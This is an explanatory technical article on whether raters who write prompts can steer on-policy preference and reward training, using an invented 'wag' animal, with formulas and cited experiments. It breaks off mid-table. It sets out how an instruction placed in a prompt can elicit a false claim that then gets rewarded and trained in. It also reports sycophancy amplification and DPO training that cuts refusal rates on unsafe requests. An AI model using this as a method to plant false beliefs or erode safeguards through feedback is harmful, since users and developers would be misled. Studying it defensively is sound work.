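# Can raters use prompts to write the outputs they reward in on-policy training?

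## What on-policy training is and who controls what

On-policy training methods adjust a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. The model answers prompts, someone scores the answers, and a training program changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. The name comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, where a "policy" is the rule that picks the next action. For a language model, the policy is the model and the action is the text it outputs.

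In on-policy training, the model learns from text it generates itself, which a rater scores but doesn't write. The rater can be a paid annotator, an ordinary user, a customer's reward function or another model. Many raters also write the prompt, so they can ask for a particular answer and reward it when the model produces it. They may therefore be able to do more than strengthen what the model already does, although people often infer otherwise because raters don't write the outputs.

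### From a prompt to an output

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the output ends. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write this as

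$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an output made up of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$. Each probability depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The prompt appears in every factor, so changing the prompt can change the probability of every token.

A rater might want the model to say that the "wag", an invented animal, is real. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) made up the wag for a study of user feedback. The bare prompt is the question as later users would ask it: "What is a wag?" Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that the model calls the wag real in one sample out of a million under the bare prompt. Suppose also that the rater can add an instruction to describe the wag either as a real animal or as a myth, picking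 at random, and that half of the samples then call it real.

### From a score to new weights

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the general method. The training program computes the change to the weights that would make the sampled output more likely, then multiplies that change by a number that measures how good the output was. The output becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. The number is usually the advantage, which is how much better the output scored than the average output for the same prompt. Many set-ups add a KL penalty, which discourages moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a frozen reference copy.

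GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) estimates that average by sampling a group of outputs for one prompt. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the rater samples eight answers with the added instruction, four of them call the wag real, and the rater gives those four a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the four get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1. Under the bare prompt, all eight answers would almost certainly call the wag imaginary. Every reward would then be 0, so every advantage would be 0 and the rewards would not change the model. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) call this the learning cliff in *Off-Context GRPO*.

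Two other common methods learn directly from records of preferences or votes. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) takes a prompt with a preferred and a rejected output and widens the gap between their probabilities, relative to the reference copy. Lambert describes cases where the gap widens even though both probabilities fall, because the rejected output's probability falls further. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) takes single outputs, each with an upvote or a downvote, and raises or lowers their probabilities accordingly, again relative to the reference copy.

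The DPO and KTO calculations do not depend on who wrote the output. Lambert gives the example of the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 model families, whose developers used preferred answers from a large Qwen model and rejected answers from a very small one. The on-policy restriction allows raters to score outputs the model sampled but not to supply or edit outputs. It is therefore a rule about how developers collect data, and the loss function does not enforce it.

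### On-policy, off-policy and supervised training

Supervised training on human-written answers skips the sampling step. A person writes an answer, and the training program raises the probability of each token in it, however unlikely the model was to produce that answer unaided. Someone who wants the model to call the wag real only has to write a paragraph about real wags. The answers aren't scored either, because the program trains the model to imitate every demonstration.

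Zhao and colleagues classify the field's methods by where the outputs come from. In on-policy learning, they come from the current version of the model. In off-policy learning, they come from human writers, a stronger model, or an older version of the same model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) counts GRPO and its relatives REINFORCE and PPO as on-policy. DPO can be either. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that DPO on a fixed dataset is off-policy. They make it on-policy by sampling two fresh answers at every step, having another model choose between them, and updating immediately.

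In practice, the term "on-policy" is used somewhat loosely. Lambert notes that training programs commonly take one to four steps on a batch of outputs before sampling again, so the later steps use text from a slightly older version of the model. The usual correction is an importance weight, which is the probability of the output under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. People who collect preference data use "on-policy" even more loosely, to mean outputs from the current family of models.

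### Who fills in the training record

Each record in feedback training has a prompt, an output and a score. The table shows who usually controls each of these in four ways of collecting data.

| Way of collecting data | Who controls the prompt | Who controls the output | Who controls the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration writing | Developer or annotator | Annotator | Nobody: every answer counts as good |
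| Pairwise rating | Developer or annotator | The model, sampling two or more answers | Annotator |
| Thumbs-up button | User | The model | User |
| Customer-supplied reward function | Customer | The model | Customer, through a program |

Only the demonstration writer directly controls the output. In the last two rows, one party appears in both of the other columns, and the same can happen in pairwise rating. In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces, the annotator talked with the model and then chose between two replies, so one person wrote the prompts and rated the outputs. Lambert lists whether different people should do these two jobs as an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman. The concern is sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with whoever is asking. Separating the jobs would also stop an annotator from requesting an answer and then rewarding it, but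 it would make long conversations impractical to rate.

A customer's reward function deserves some care because it runs without a person reading the outputs. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the ordinary kind, such as a unit test for code or an exact-match check against a known answer. A program that checks for the right number can just as easily check for the sentence "wags are real" across thousands of samples.

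The score column carries very little information. According to the lay summary of *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a single bit per attempt, whereas a prompt can contain pages of text. A rater who writes the prompt can therefore put information there directly. This is compatible with the observation by Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), which seems right, that from an information-theoretic point of view training "cannot create any new information via on-policy sampling". The claim about wags is already in the prompt, so the model only has to copy it into the output.

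### The assumption in two versions

The belief that raters can only strengthen existing behaviour comes in a strict version and a practical one, and they need different evidence.

If a model gives an output zero probability, no rater can reward it, because the model never produces it for scoring. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) makes the related point that reinforcement learning changes behaviour in the states the current model reaches, and does not directly insert a passage that the model never generates.

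Hillel and colleagues report that developers have regarded training on user feedback as low-risk, partly on the grounds that users can only talk to the model and rate its replies, and so cannot steer it to content of their choosing.

The strict version does little to support the practical one. The set of outputs to which a model gives non-zero probability for a given prompt is its support, and for ordinary language models the support contains nearly everything. The last step in computing token probabilities is a softmax, which turns each token's raw score $z_i$ into

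$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

An exponential is never zero, so every token gets some probability. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Invisible Leash* that every finite output the generation rules permit also has positive probability. "Wags are real animals" is therefore in the support under the bare prompt, as is every other sentence about wags. The exception is systems that sample only from the most likely tokens and set the probability of the others to exactly zero. For these systems, the strict version does rule out some outputs.

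Whether a rater gets anything to reward depends on how large the probability is. Wu and colleagues give the chance that at least one of $n$ independent samples succeeds as $1-(1-s)^n$, where $s$ is the chance that one sample succeeds. With the made-up numbers from before, eight samples under the bare prompt have about an 8-in-a-million chance of containing a real wag, and even odds would take nearly 700,000 samples. With the added instruction, eight samples contain at least one 99.6% of the time.

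The more useful term is therefore coverage, meaning how much probability the starting model gives to the outputs that training is meant to strengthen. Zhao and colleagues likewise find exact support "too broad" to be useful and replace it with effective support, which keeps only behaviour above some probability threshold. They define it relative to a distribution of prompts, which matters here because support and coverage both depend on the prompt as well as the model. The same weights give poor coverage of real wags for one prompt and excellent coverage for another, and the rater picks the prompt. Even if a system sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero, an added instruction can raise the needed tokens above the cutoff.

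Respectable evidence still supports the practical version, as long as the prompts stay fixed. Wu and colleagues compared six trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with the models they started from, taking up to thousands of samples per question. The trained models could still solve 93 to 99% of the questions that the starting models could, and at most 2% of the questions they solved were new. One trained model gained 48 questions and lost 175. Wu and colleagues also trained one starting model on one dataset in two ways. Supervised training held or widened the range of solved questions on all six benchmarks, while DAPO, a variant of GRPO, narrowed it on four. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports a similar pattern for single tokens. At the positions where DAPO had changed a model most, only about 5% of the tokens that became most likely had started with a probability below 0.01.

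*SAGE* (2026) formalizes the pattern as a theorem: standard reinforcement learning with a KL penalty cannot give a correct output non-negligible probability unless the reference model already did. It also proves that adding a guide function, which reshapes the distribution that training aims for, can remove this limit. All of this concerns models answering ordinary questions, so the measurements don't cover a rater who rewrites the question. An added instruction looks more like SAGE's guide function than like its standard case.

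### Three ways to update after a prompted sample

Suppose the instruction has worked and the model has written a paragraph about real wags. The sampling prompt is the text the model saw when it wrote that paragraph, which was the instruction plus the question. The training prompt is the text paired with the paragraph when the weights are updated. The two prompts can differ, and whether they do makes a large difference to what the model learns from the reward.

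The simplest option is to keep the sampling prompt, which is fully on-policy. The model then becomes more likely to call wags real when asked to choose between real and mythical, which is not yet what the rater wanted. Behaviour under the bare prompt can change only through transfer, in which rewards given under one prompt affect behaviour under another. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses this approach for hard problems. It puts outside text into the prompt as context, keeps the updates on-policy, and relies on what it calls back-generalization to carry the gains over to the plain problem. Agrawal and colleagues warn that this transfer isn't guaranteed, and they construct a toy case where training under the guided prompt selects a policy that is useless under the original one.

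The trainer can instead remove the added instruction and pair the paragraph with "What is a wag?" alone, which researchers call context distillation. *P^2O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with mathematics problems. It adds a helpful template to the prompt for sampling and removes it for the update. The reward then directly affects how the model responds to the bare prompt, without relying on transfer from the prompt with the instruction.

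A trainer can also replace the prompt that produced an output with a different one. In a harmless example from Lambert, a developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, and then asks for a goldfish poem without that condition. The developer puts both poems into the preference data under the first prompt, with the first poem as preferred and the second as rejected, although the model wrote the second in answer to the other prompt. A trainer could similarly pair a paragraph from a fantasy story about wags with a factual question about animals.

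Removing or swapping the prompt means that training is no longer strictly on-policy. It still meets a loose definition because the current weights produced the text, but they did so under a different prompt, and the model might almost never write that text under the training prompt. Lu and colleagues treat the mismatch as an off-policy problem and discard tokens whose probability ratio between the two prompts falls outside 0.01 to 10. Agrawal and colleagues multiply by an importance weight, which is the probability under the bare prompt divided by the probability under the sampling prompt. For the wag, that weight would average two in a million over the successful samples, so a full correction would cancel nearly everything the rater gained from the instruction.

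Removing the instruction from the prompt without any correction leaves a record that pairs a plain question with text the rater asked for. A demonstration writer would have produced much the same record, even though the rater followed the on-policy restriction and neither supplied nor edited any output. However, the rater usually can't choose whether the instruction is removed. A user with a thumbs-up button can put an instruction into the prompt, but only whoever runs the training can take it out before the update.

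## What the mathematics says about rewarding rare outputs

Rewarding a prompted output changes a model's answer to the bare prompt only if the model produces the wanted output often enough under the sampling prompt and the resulting change in the weights carries over to the bare prompt. Much about both conditions can be worked out from the softmax function alone, which turns raw scores into probabilities.

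### The push on a two-way choice

In a simplified case, the answer to "What is a wag?" is either "real" or "imaginary". The elicitation rate, $p$, is the share of samples under a given prompt that contain the wanted output. The rater gives "real" a reward of 1 and "imaginary" a reward of 0, so the average reward is also $p$.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the general rule for how the expected reward $V$ responds to the raw score $z_a$ of an action $a$:

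$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_a} = \pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a) - V\bigr)$$

The push on an action's score is the action's probability times its advantage. "Real" has probability $p$ and advantage $1-p$, so its push is $p(1-p)$. "Imaginary" has probability $1-p$ and advantage $-p$, so its push is $-p(1-p)$. The gap between the two scores therefore grows at a rate of $2p(1-p)$ times the step size. This gap equals the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$.

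The product $p(1-p)$ includes $p$ because the model has to produce an output before anyone can reward it, and $1-p$ because an output that appears every time is no better than average. The product peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5. When $p$ is one in a million, the product is almost exactly one in a million, which is 250,000 times smaller than the peak.

These are averages, and small groups of samples make the low end worse than it sounds, because most groups teach nothing at all. A group of eight contains both a success and a failure with probability

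$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

At $p = 0.005$, about 3.9% of groups produce an update from the reward, compared with 98.8% at $p = 0.43$.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which with groups of eight reduces the 250,000-fold difference only to about 175,000-fold. The division gives a lone success among eight an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 for a success in an evenly split group, but it has no effect on groups without a success, where every advantage is zero. In very large groups, it would reduce the difference to 500-fold.

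### How much the starting point matters

Mei and colleagues prove that softmax policy gradient, with exact gradients instead of sampled ones, converges to the best action from any positive starting probability. After $t$ steps the shortfall in reward is at most $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action has during training, so the guarantee is weak when $c$ is tiny. If we add up the two-way push from the previous section at their step size of 0.4, "real" takes about 1.25 million steps to climb from one in a million to 50%, and then about 135 more to reach 99%.

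Their three-action example shows that the starting point can matter even when no probability is especially small. The actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A run that starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% for these actions gets close to the best policy within 100 steps. A run that starts with 1%, 5% and 94% takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second-best action. At the bad start, the rule above pushes the 0.9 action about four times as strongly as the 1.0 action, because the 0.9 action is five times as likely. Once the 0.9 action dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9, so the best action has a small advantage as well as a small probability.

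A prompt is one way to choose the starting policy. The two starting policies in the example differ by four percentage points on each of two actions, and an added instruction can shift probabilities much further. The example also suggests that a rater who wants one exact output should be careful with partial credit, since training can reinforce a common near miss instead.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a version for full-size language models. For a single prompt $x$,

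$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\mathrm{STD}[r]^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the output length, $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the raw scores are to the weights, and $\mathrm{STD}[r]$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own outputs. If nearly all outputs earn the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, however bad that reward is. For a reward of 0 or 1 the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the ceiling is only about 63 times lower at one in a million than at one half. The ceiling is loose, and the true push in the two-way case falls much faster.

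The result also holds for PPO. The Adam optimizer doesn't solve the problem for the affected prompts, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, which prompts with varied rewards still dominate. Razin and colleagues found that higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for varied output were also inadequate, but a short round of supervised training worked. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after demonstrations for 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after demonstrations for all of them.

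Supervised training helps by making rewarded outputs common enough that scores vary across samples. An instruction in the prompt can do the same without changing the weights. But the theorem applies to each prompt separately, so the instruction restores the gradient under the sampling prompt, while the gradient under the bare prompt stays as small as before.

### What a KL penalty allows

With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best compromise between reward and closeness to the reference model has a known form:

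$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formula, but its $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here. When the reward is 1 for the wanted output and 0 for everything else, $Z$ cancels out of the odds, and the optimum multiplies the odds of the wanted output by $e^{1/\beta}$.

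| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Optimum from one in a million | Optimum from one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million | 73% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 99.995% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% | above 99.9999% |

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives typical weights of 0.01 to 0.1. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty holds a one-in-a-million output to a probability of about 2% at the optimum. That probability reaches 50% when the weight falls to about 0.072, and at 0.01 the penalty hardly restrains the output at all.

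Moving all probability onto an output that started at probability $p$ takes a KL divergence of $-\ln p$, which is 13.8 when $p$ is one in a million and 0.69 when it is one half. At $\beta = 0.1$, the corresponding KL penalties are 1.38 and 0.07, compared with a reward of 1. The instruction in the prompt reduces the penalty by raising $p$.

This fits the *SAGE* theorem about outputs of negligible probability. For any fixed multiplier, an output with a low enough starting probability stays improbable. At $\beta = 0.05$, however, the starting probability must be well below one in 485 million for this to hold. A customer who writes the reward function may also be able to change the multiplier. Raising the reward from 1 to 2 squares the multiplier, unless the training method rescales rewards, as GRPO does.

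The formula describes the end of an ideal training run, which practical algorithms only approximate near convergence. At $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal model under the bare prompt almost certainly calls wags real. But a run that has to wait for a one-in-a-million sample may never get close to that optimum, so at this setting slow learning protects the model far more than the penalty does.

### Predicting what training will amplify

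The same S-shaped growth turns up in a large training run. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) models the log-odds $L$ of a behaviour during GRPO training as

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the share of outputs that show the behaviour, $g$ is how many within-group standard deviations its rewards lie above those of the alternatives, and $\kappa\eta$ is a learning constant. This is the two-way push again, with a measured reward gap in place of 1.

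The company measured $\pi$ and $g$ from a few dozen scored groups before reinforcement learning began, and fitted the constant on one completed run. The equation then correctly predicted whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. A companion equation, in which reward rises in proportion to its within-group standard deviation, predicted the gains of individual reward components across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. Predictions based on the best result among several attempts had a correlation of 0.46. A correlation of 0.79 leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained, but it is a good result for a formula with one fitted constant.

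Beam also gives an example of an output too rare to reinforce. Reflection AI wanted the model to decline questions it couldn't answer, which it rarely did. The company first ran supervised training on a set with 66% refusals to answer and 33% correct answers. It then trained with rewards, choosing questions whose sampled answers earned different rewards. At each step, the training run also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 99% of the probability, so the strict version of the assumption about raters partly holds for Beam.

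Shapira and colleagues give a more general result about which behaviours training amplifies. For a behaviour that an output either shows or doesn't, the change in its probability at the KL optimum is

$$\frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the starting probabilities of outputs with and without the behaviour, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ within each of those sets. The difference $m_1 - m_0$ fixes the direction. Their subject is sycophancy, so the behaviour is agreeing with a false belief in the user's prompt, and it grows exactly when agreement earns more than correction by this measure. They found such reward gaps to be common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered.

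They also conclude that a model that is confident whatever the user believes is largely unaffected, because $p_1 p_0$ is then close to zero. That seems right for moderate optimization, but it fails when the multiplier is very large. In the last row of the table, a starting probability of one in a million ends at 99.8%. Confidence also depends on the prompt. A model that is sure about wags when asked plainly may become less sure when the user opens with a firm belief in them, and the rater may be the person who writes that opening.

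### How a reward under one prompt changes another

Everything so far concerns one prompt at a time. To get from the sampling prompt to the bare prompt, take a single update on an output $y$ with training prompt $s$. It moves the weights by the step size $\eta$ times the advantage $A$ times the gradient of $\log \pi(y \mid s)$. To first order, the log-probability of an output $y'$ under the bare prompt $b$ then changes by

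$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid b) \approx \eta\,A\,\bigl\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y' \mid b),\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid s) \bigr\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large and positive when the same weight changes would raise both log-probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) analyzes neural network training through one-step influences like this one. Ren splits each influence into the similarity of the two examples as the network represents them, a normalization term, and the gap between the current prediction and the target.

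The formula contains no factor for how often the model would produce $y'$ under the bare prompt, which is the main reason prompts can overcome poor coverage. Under the prompt with the instruction, rewards arrive in nearly every group, and each one can raise the log-probability of the bare-prompt answer, however rare that answer is. Adding to the log-probability multiplies the probability. If each step added 0.01, it would take roughly 1,300 steps to go from one in a million to one half. This is only a guide to scale, because the inner product would change during training.

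The importance weight that Agrawal and colleagues use would put the missing factor back.

Removing the instruction before the update makes $s$ and $b$ the same, so the inner product for the sampled text is the squared length of a single gradient, which can't be negative. A small enough step with a positive advantage is then certain to make that text more likely under the bare prompt. If the instruction is kept, the inner product can have either sign and any size.

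### Dictating the text or teaching it

The formula also implies that a rater who keeps the instruction in the training prompt can hardly teach the model the same words that the instruction dictates. This is a derivation, not a published experimental result.

If the model gives a token probability $q$, the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to the logits is a vector whose entries are $1-q$ for the token itself and minus the probability of each other token. The length of this vector is between $1-q$ and $\sqrt{2}(1-q)$. The gradient for the weights is this vector multiplied by the derivative of the logits with respect to the weights, so a token that the model was already almost certain to output produces almost no learning.

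Copied text consists of such tokens. Suppose the instruction contains two paragraphs about wags and asks the model to pick one at random. The word that settles the choice has a probability of one half, and each word after it is copied with a probability of 0.999. The table gives the length for each kind of word, assuming that without the instruction the word that settles the choice would have a probability of one in a million and a typical later word would have a probability of 0.1.

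| Instruction | In the training prompt? | Word that settles the choice | Each copied word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of two paragraphs | Kept | 0.71 | about 0.001 |
| Repeat this one paragraph | Kept | about 0.001 | about 0.001 |
| Either of these | Removed | 1.41 | 0.9 to 1.3 |

The pushes from a hundred copied words would add up to at most 0.14 even if they all pointed the same way, compared with 0.71 for the choice. Training with the prompt kept therefore teaches the model mainly the choice, whereas training with it removed teaches the text.

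The rater's worst plan is to ask for one fixed paragraph and keep the prompt. In GRPO, all eight samples succeed, so every advantage is zero. A method that learns from single upvotes avoids the zero advantages, but its gradient is still tiny. Telling the model to pick at random helps because it brings the probability of the choice to $p = 0.5$, where the push is largest.

It is less clear what the model learns from the choice. Preferring the paragraph about real wags is consistent with a belief that wags are real, but also with a habit of taking the first option on a list or of picking the more factual-sounding option when asked to pick at random. Only changes that involve the weights behind the ordinary answer will show up under the bare prompt, and the mathematics doesn't determine which changes those will be. The argument about copied text may also have a gap. The gradient at the word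 that settles the choice passes through the parts of the network that process the whole instruction, so the dictated content might have some effect on the weights even though the copied words contribute almost nothing.

A looser instruction gives the rater less control but lets the model learn more. If the rater asks for a description of the wag as a real animal and leaves the details open, the model is uncertain about the descriptive words, so they carry gradient. But the model then makes up the details, and the rater can only select among them. The vote-only experiment by Hillel and colleagues directly tests how much of what the rater wants reaches the model this way.

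### Preference pairs and single votes

The penalty on rare outputs looks quite different in DPO and KTO. For a preferred output $y^+$ and a rejected output $y^-$, the DPO loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. When training starts, the model and the reference copy are identical, so the expression in brackets is zero for every pair. The derivative with respect to the difference in log-probabilities then has size $\beta/2$. This is true whether the preferred output had a probability of one half or one in a million.

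KTO behaves the same way. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the output's probability under the model and its probability under the reference copy, subtracts an estimate of the model's overall KL divergence from that copy, multiplies the result by $\beta$ and applies the same function $\sigma$. At the start of training, the log ratio and the KL estimate are both zero and the slope of $\sigma$ is 1/4, so every upvote has the weight $\beta/4$, up to a constant that developers may set differently for upvotes and downvotes.

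Once a record exists, the loss doesn't give it less weight for being rare. Rarity only makes the record harder to collect, and a rater can solve that by writing a prompt that elicits the output. The equal weight also lasts for a while. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the instruction removed, a pair that prefers "real" to "imaginary" still has 40% of its starting weight when the two have become equally likely under the bare prompt. But pairs with equal weight don't necessarily produce equal learning, because the gradients of the log-probabilities still depend on the training prompt. The trade-off between dictating and teaching therefore applies here too.

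### What coverage costs

Theorists usually measure coverage with a ratio. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest value of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over all prompts and outputs. For a policy that always calls the wag real, that ratio is 1,000,000 under the bare prompt and 2 under the instruction to pick at random.

DPO on a fixed dataset provably needs a bound, for every possible policy, on the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. Reinforcement learning with fresh samples and a KL penalty needs that bound only for policies within some KL distance of the reference. In the counterexample for DPO, the reference model only ever produces two of three possible responses. A DPO policy can match the rewards for those two almost perfectly and still give the remaining probability to the third, because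 the third never appears in the dataset. A KL penalty computed on the policy's own fresh samples would detect this, since the third response would start to appear in them.

In experiments, adding such a penalty to DPO reduced the measured KL divergence of a 1.4-billion-parameter summarization model from 44.9 to 27.1, and its win rate rose from 42% to 46%.

The counterexample is about unseen responses, but the same reasoning applies to unseen prompts. A KL penalty computed under the rater's prompt does not directly limit drift under the bare prompt. If every training record includes the instruction, the measured KL could stay small and steady while the model's answers to the bare prompt change.

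Kim and colleagues study how many labelled samples preference learning needs, using a simplified model whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features. They measure coverage through those features. In the worst case, DPO needs roughly $C$ samples, where $C$ is the coverage constant, before it learns anything useful, whether it samples from the original model or from the current one. To reduce the error to $\varepsilon$, DPO on a fixed dataset needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ samples. On-policy DPO needs only about $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$, because each update produces a model that covers the target better, which makes the next batch more informative. With $C$ at a million and $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, that is about ten billion samples for the fixed dataset and several million for on-policy DPO, ignoring constant factors.

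On-policy sampling greatly reduces the sampling needed in the later stages, but not the sampling needed to get started. A prompt that raises the elicitation rate reduces that initial requirement, at least under the sampling prompt. Kim and colleagues avoid the requirement by drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution, which they design in advance to give informative comparisons. Their method converges in two rounds, with no dependence on the starting model's coverage. Sampling with a rater's instruction and removing it before the update is a crude version of the same idea.

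Their analysis assumes that the labels reflect the true preferences. Otherwise, they note, the model converges to the labeller's preferences, whether those are good or bad.

### When probability goes somewhere else

When DPO lowers the probability of both outputs in a pair, the total probability of other outputs must rise. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the drop in the preferred output's probability "likelihood displacement".

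In experiments with a single prompt and one-word answers, training a model to prefer one answer to another made the preferred answer less likely. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was one of the words that became more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" reduced the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely.

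In the more worrying case, Razin and colleagues sampled two answers from the model itself for each of a set of unsafe requests, labelled refusals as preferable, and trained the model on the pairs. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so most of the training consisted of preferring one refusal to another.

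The paper explains this displacement geometrically. The model represents each word as a vector, and an update moves it along the difference between the preferred vector and the rejected one. If "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, their shared meaning mostly cancels out, and the remaining difference can point towards unrelated or opposite words. For longer outputs, the paper derives a similarity score from the model's internal representations. This score correctly ranked groups of training pairs by how much displacement they would cause. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall in refusals.

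When a rater chooses between two close variants, the choice can shift the model towards text the rater never asked for. Choosing between real and imaginary wags is safer, because those pairs resemble the pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal, which tended to score low.

Displacement isn't always harmful. Song and colleagues show that when a dataset contains only mediocre responses, both responses in a pair may lose probability because the model is correctly moving towards a better response outside the dataset. But displacement can persist. In the experiments in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.99% of the preferred summaries that had lost probability after one pass through the data kept losing it in the next pass under DPO, compared with 10.91% under a modified loss.

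Researchers disagree about what causes displacement. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred response, as intended, and the paper suggests that spillover between training examples may cause displacement. Spillover can't be the only cause, because Razin and colleagues found displacement when training on only one example.

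Ren's explanation is the squeezing effect, which comes from pushing down an output that is already very unlikely. Under the softmax rule, a lone downvote raises the raw score of every other output in proportion to its own current probability. Suppose that under the bare prompt the model calls the wag imaginary 90% of the time, a kind of bird 9% of the time and real 1% of the time, and that a user downvotes some fourth answer with almost no probability. After renormalization, "imaginary" gains and the other two lose, with "real" losing a larger share of its probability than "a kind of bird". *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces this kind of redistribution in ordinary logistic regression. Its remedy weakens the push on a rejected response once that response has become very unlikely.

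Razin and colleagues object that the squeezing effect can't explain displacement, because a preferred response cannot lose probability in the linear setting that Ren and Sutherland analysed. They are right for a single pair of one-word responses. The upward push on the preferred word and the downward push on the rejected one have equal weight, so their effects on all other words cancel, and the preferred word always gains. The squeezing calculation is still correct for a downvote with no matching upvote. The cancellation can also fail when two long outputs diverge, because their later words then have different contexts.

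GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so the same cancellation occurs at a word that all the samples share, but it doesn't protect other prompts that use the same weights. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) applies the squeezing argument to GRPO and concludes that lowering an action's probability might encourage the mistake it was meant to correct.

A user with only a thumbs-down button can therefore do very little directly about wags under the bare prompt. Downvoting a confident "imaginary" produces almost no gradient at that word, and downvoting rare alternatives makes "imaginary" more likely. If the prompt tells the model to pick at random, a downvote on "imaginary" lowers its score and raises the score of "real" by the same amount.

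## Experiments that vary how likely a behaviour is before training

If training reinforces rare outputs slowly, the same rewards should work much better on an output that starts out more common. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by changing how often several models wrote a particular sentence, then rewarding the models for writing it.

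### One sentence at different starting rates

The target sentence was the unpunctuated movie quote "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get". Clay and colleagues compared three versions of each model. The first was unmodified. They trained the second on movie quotes, with the target making up 20% of the mix, so that it wrote the target more often. They trained the third to push the target's probability towards zero.

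An output earned a reward of 0 if it lacked the exact sentence and between 0.5 and 1 if it contained it, with less reward the more other text it included. The table shows the share of outputs with the sentence before and after reinforcement learning, measured on 10,000 samples.

| Model | Boosted version | Unmodified version | Suppressed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
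| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

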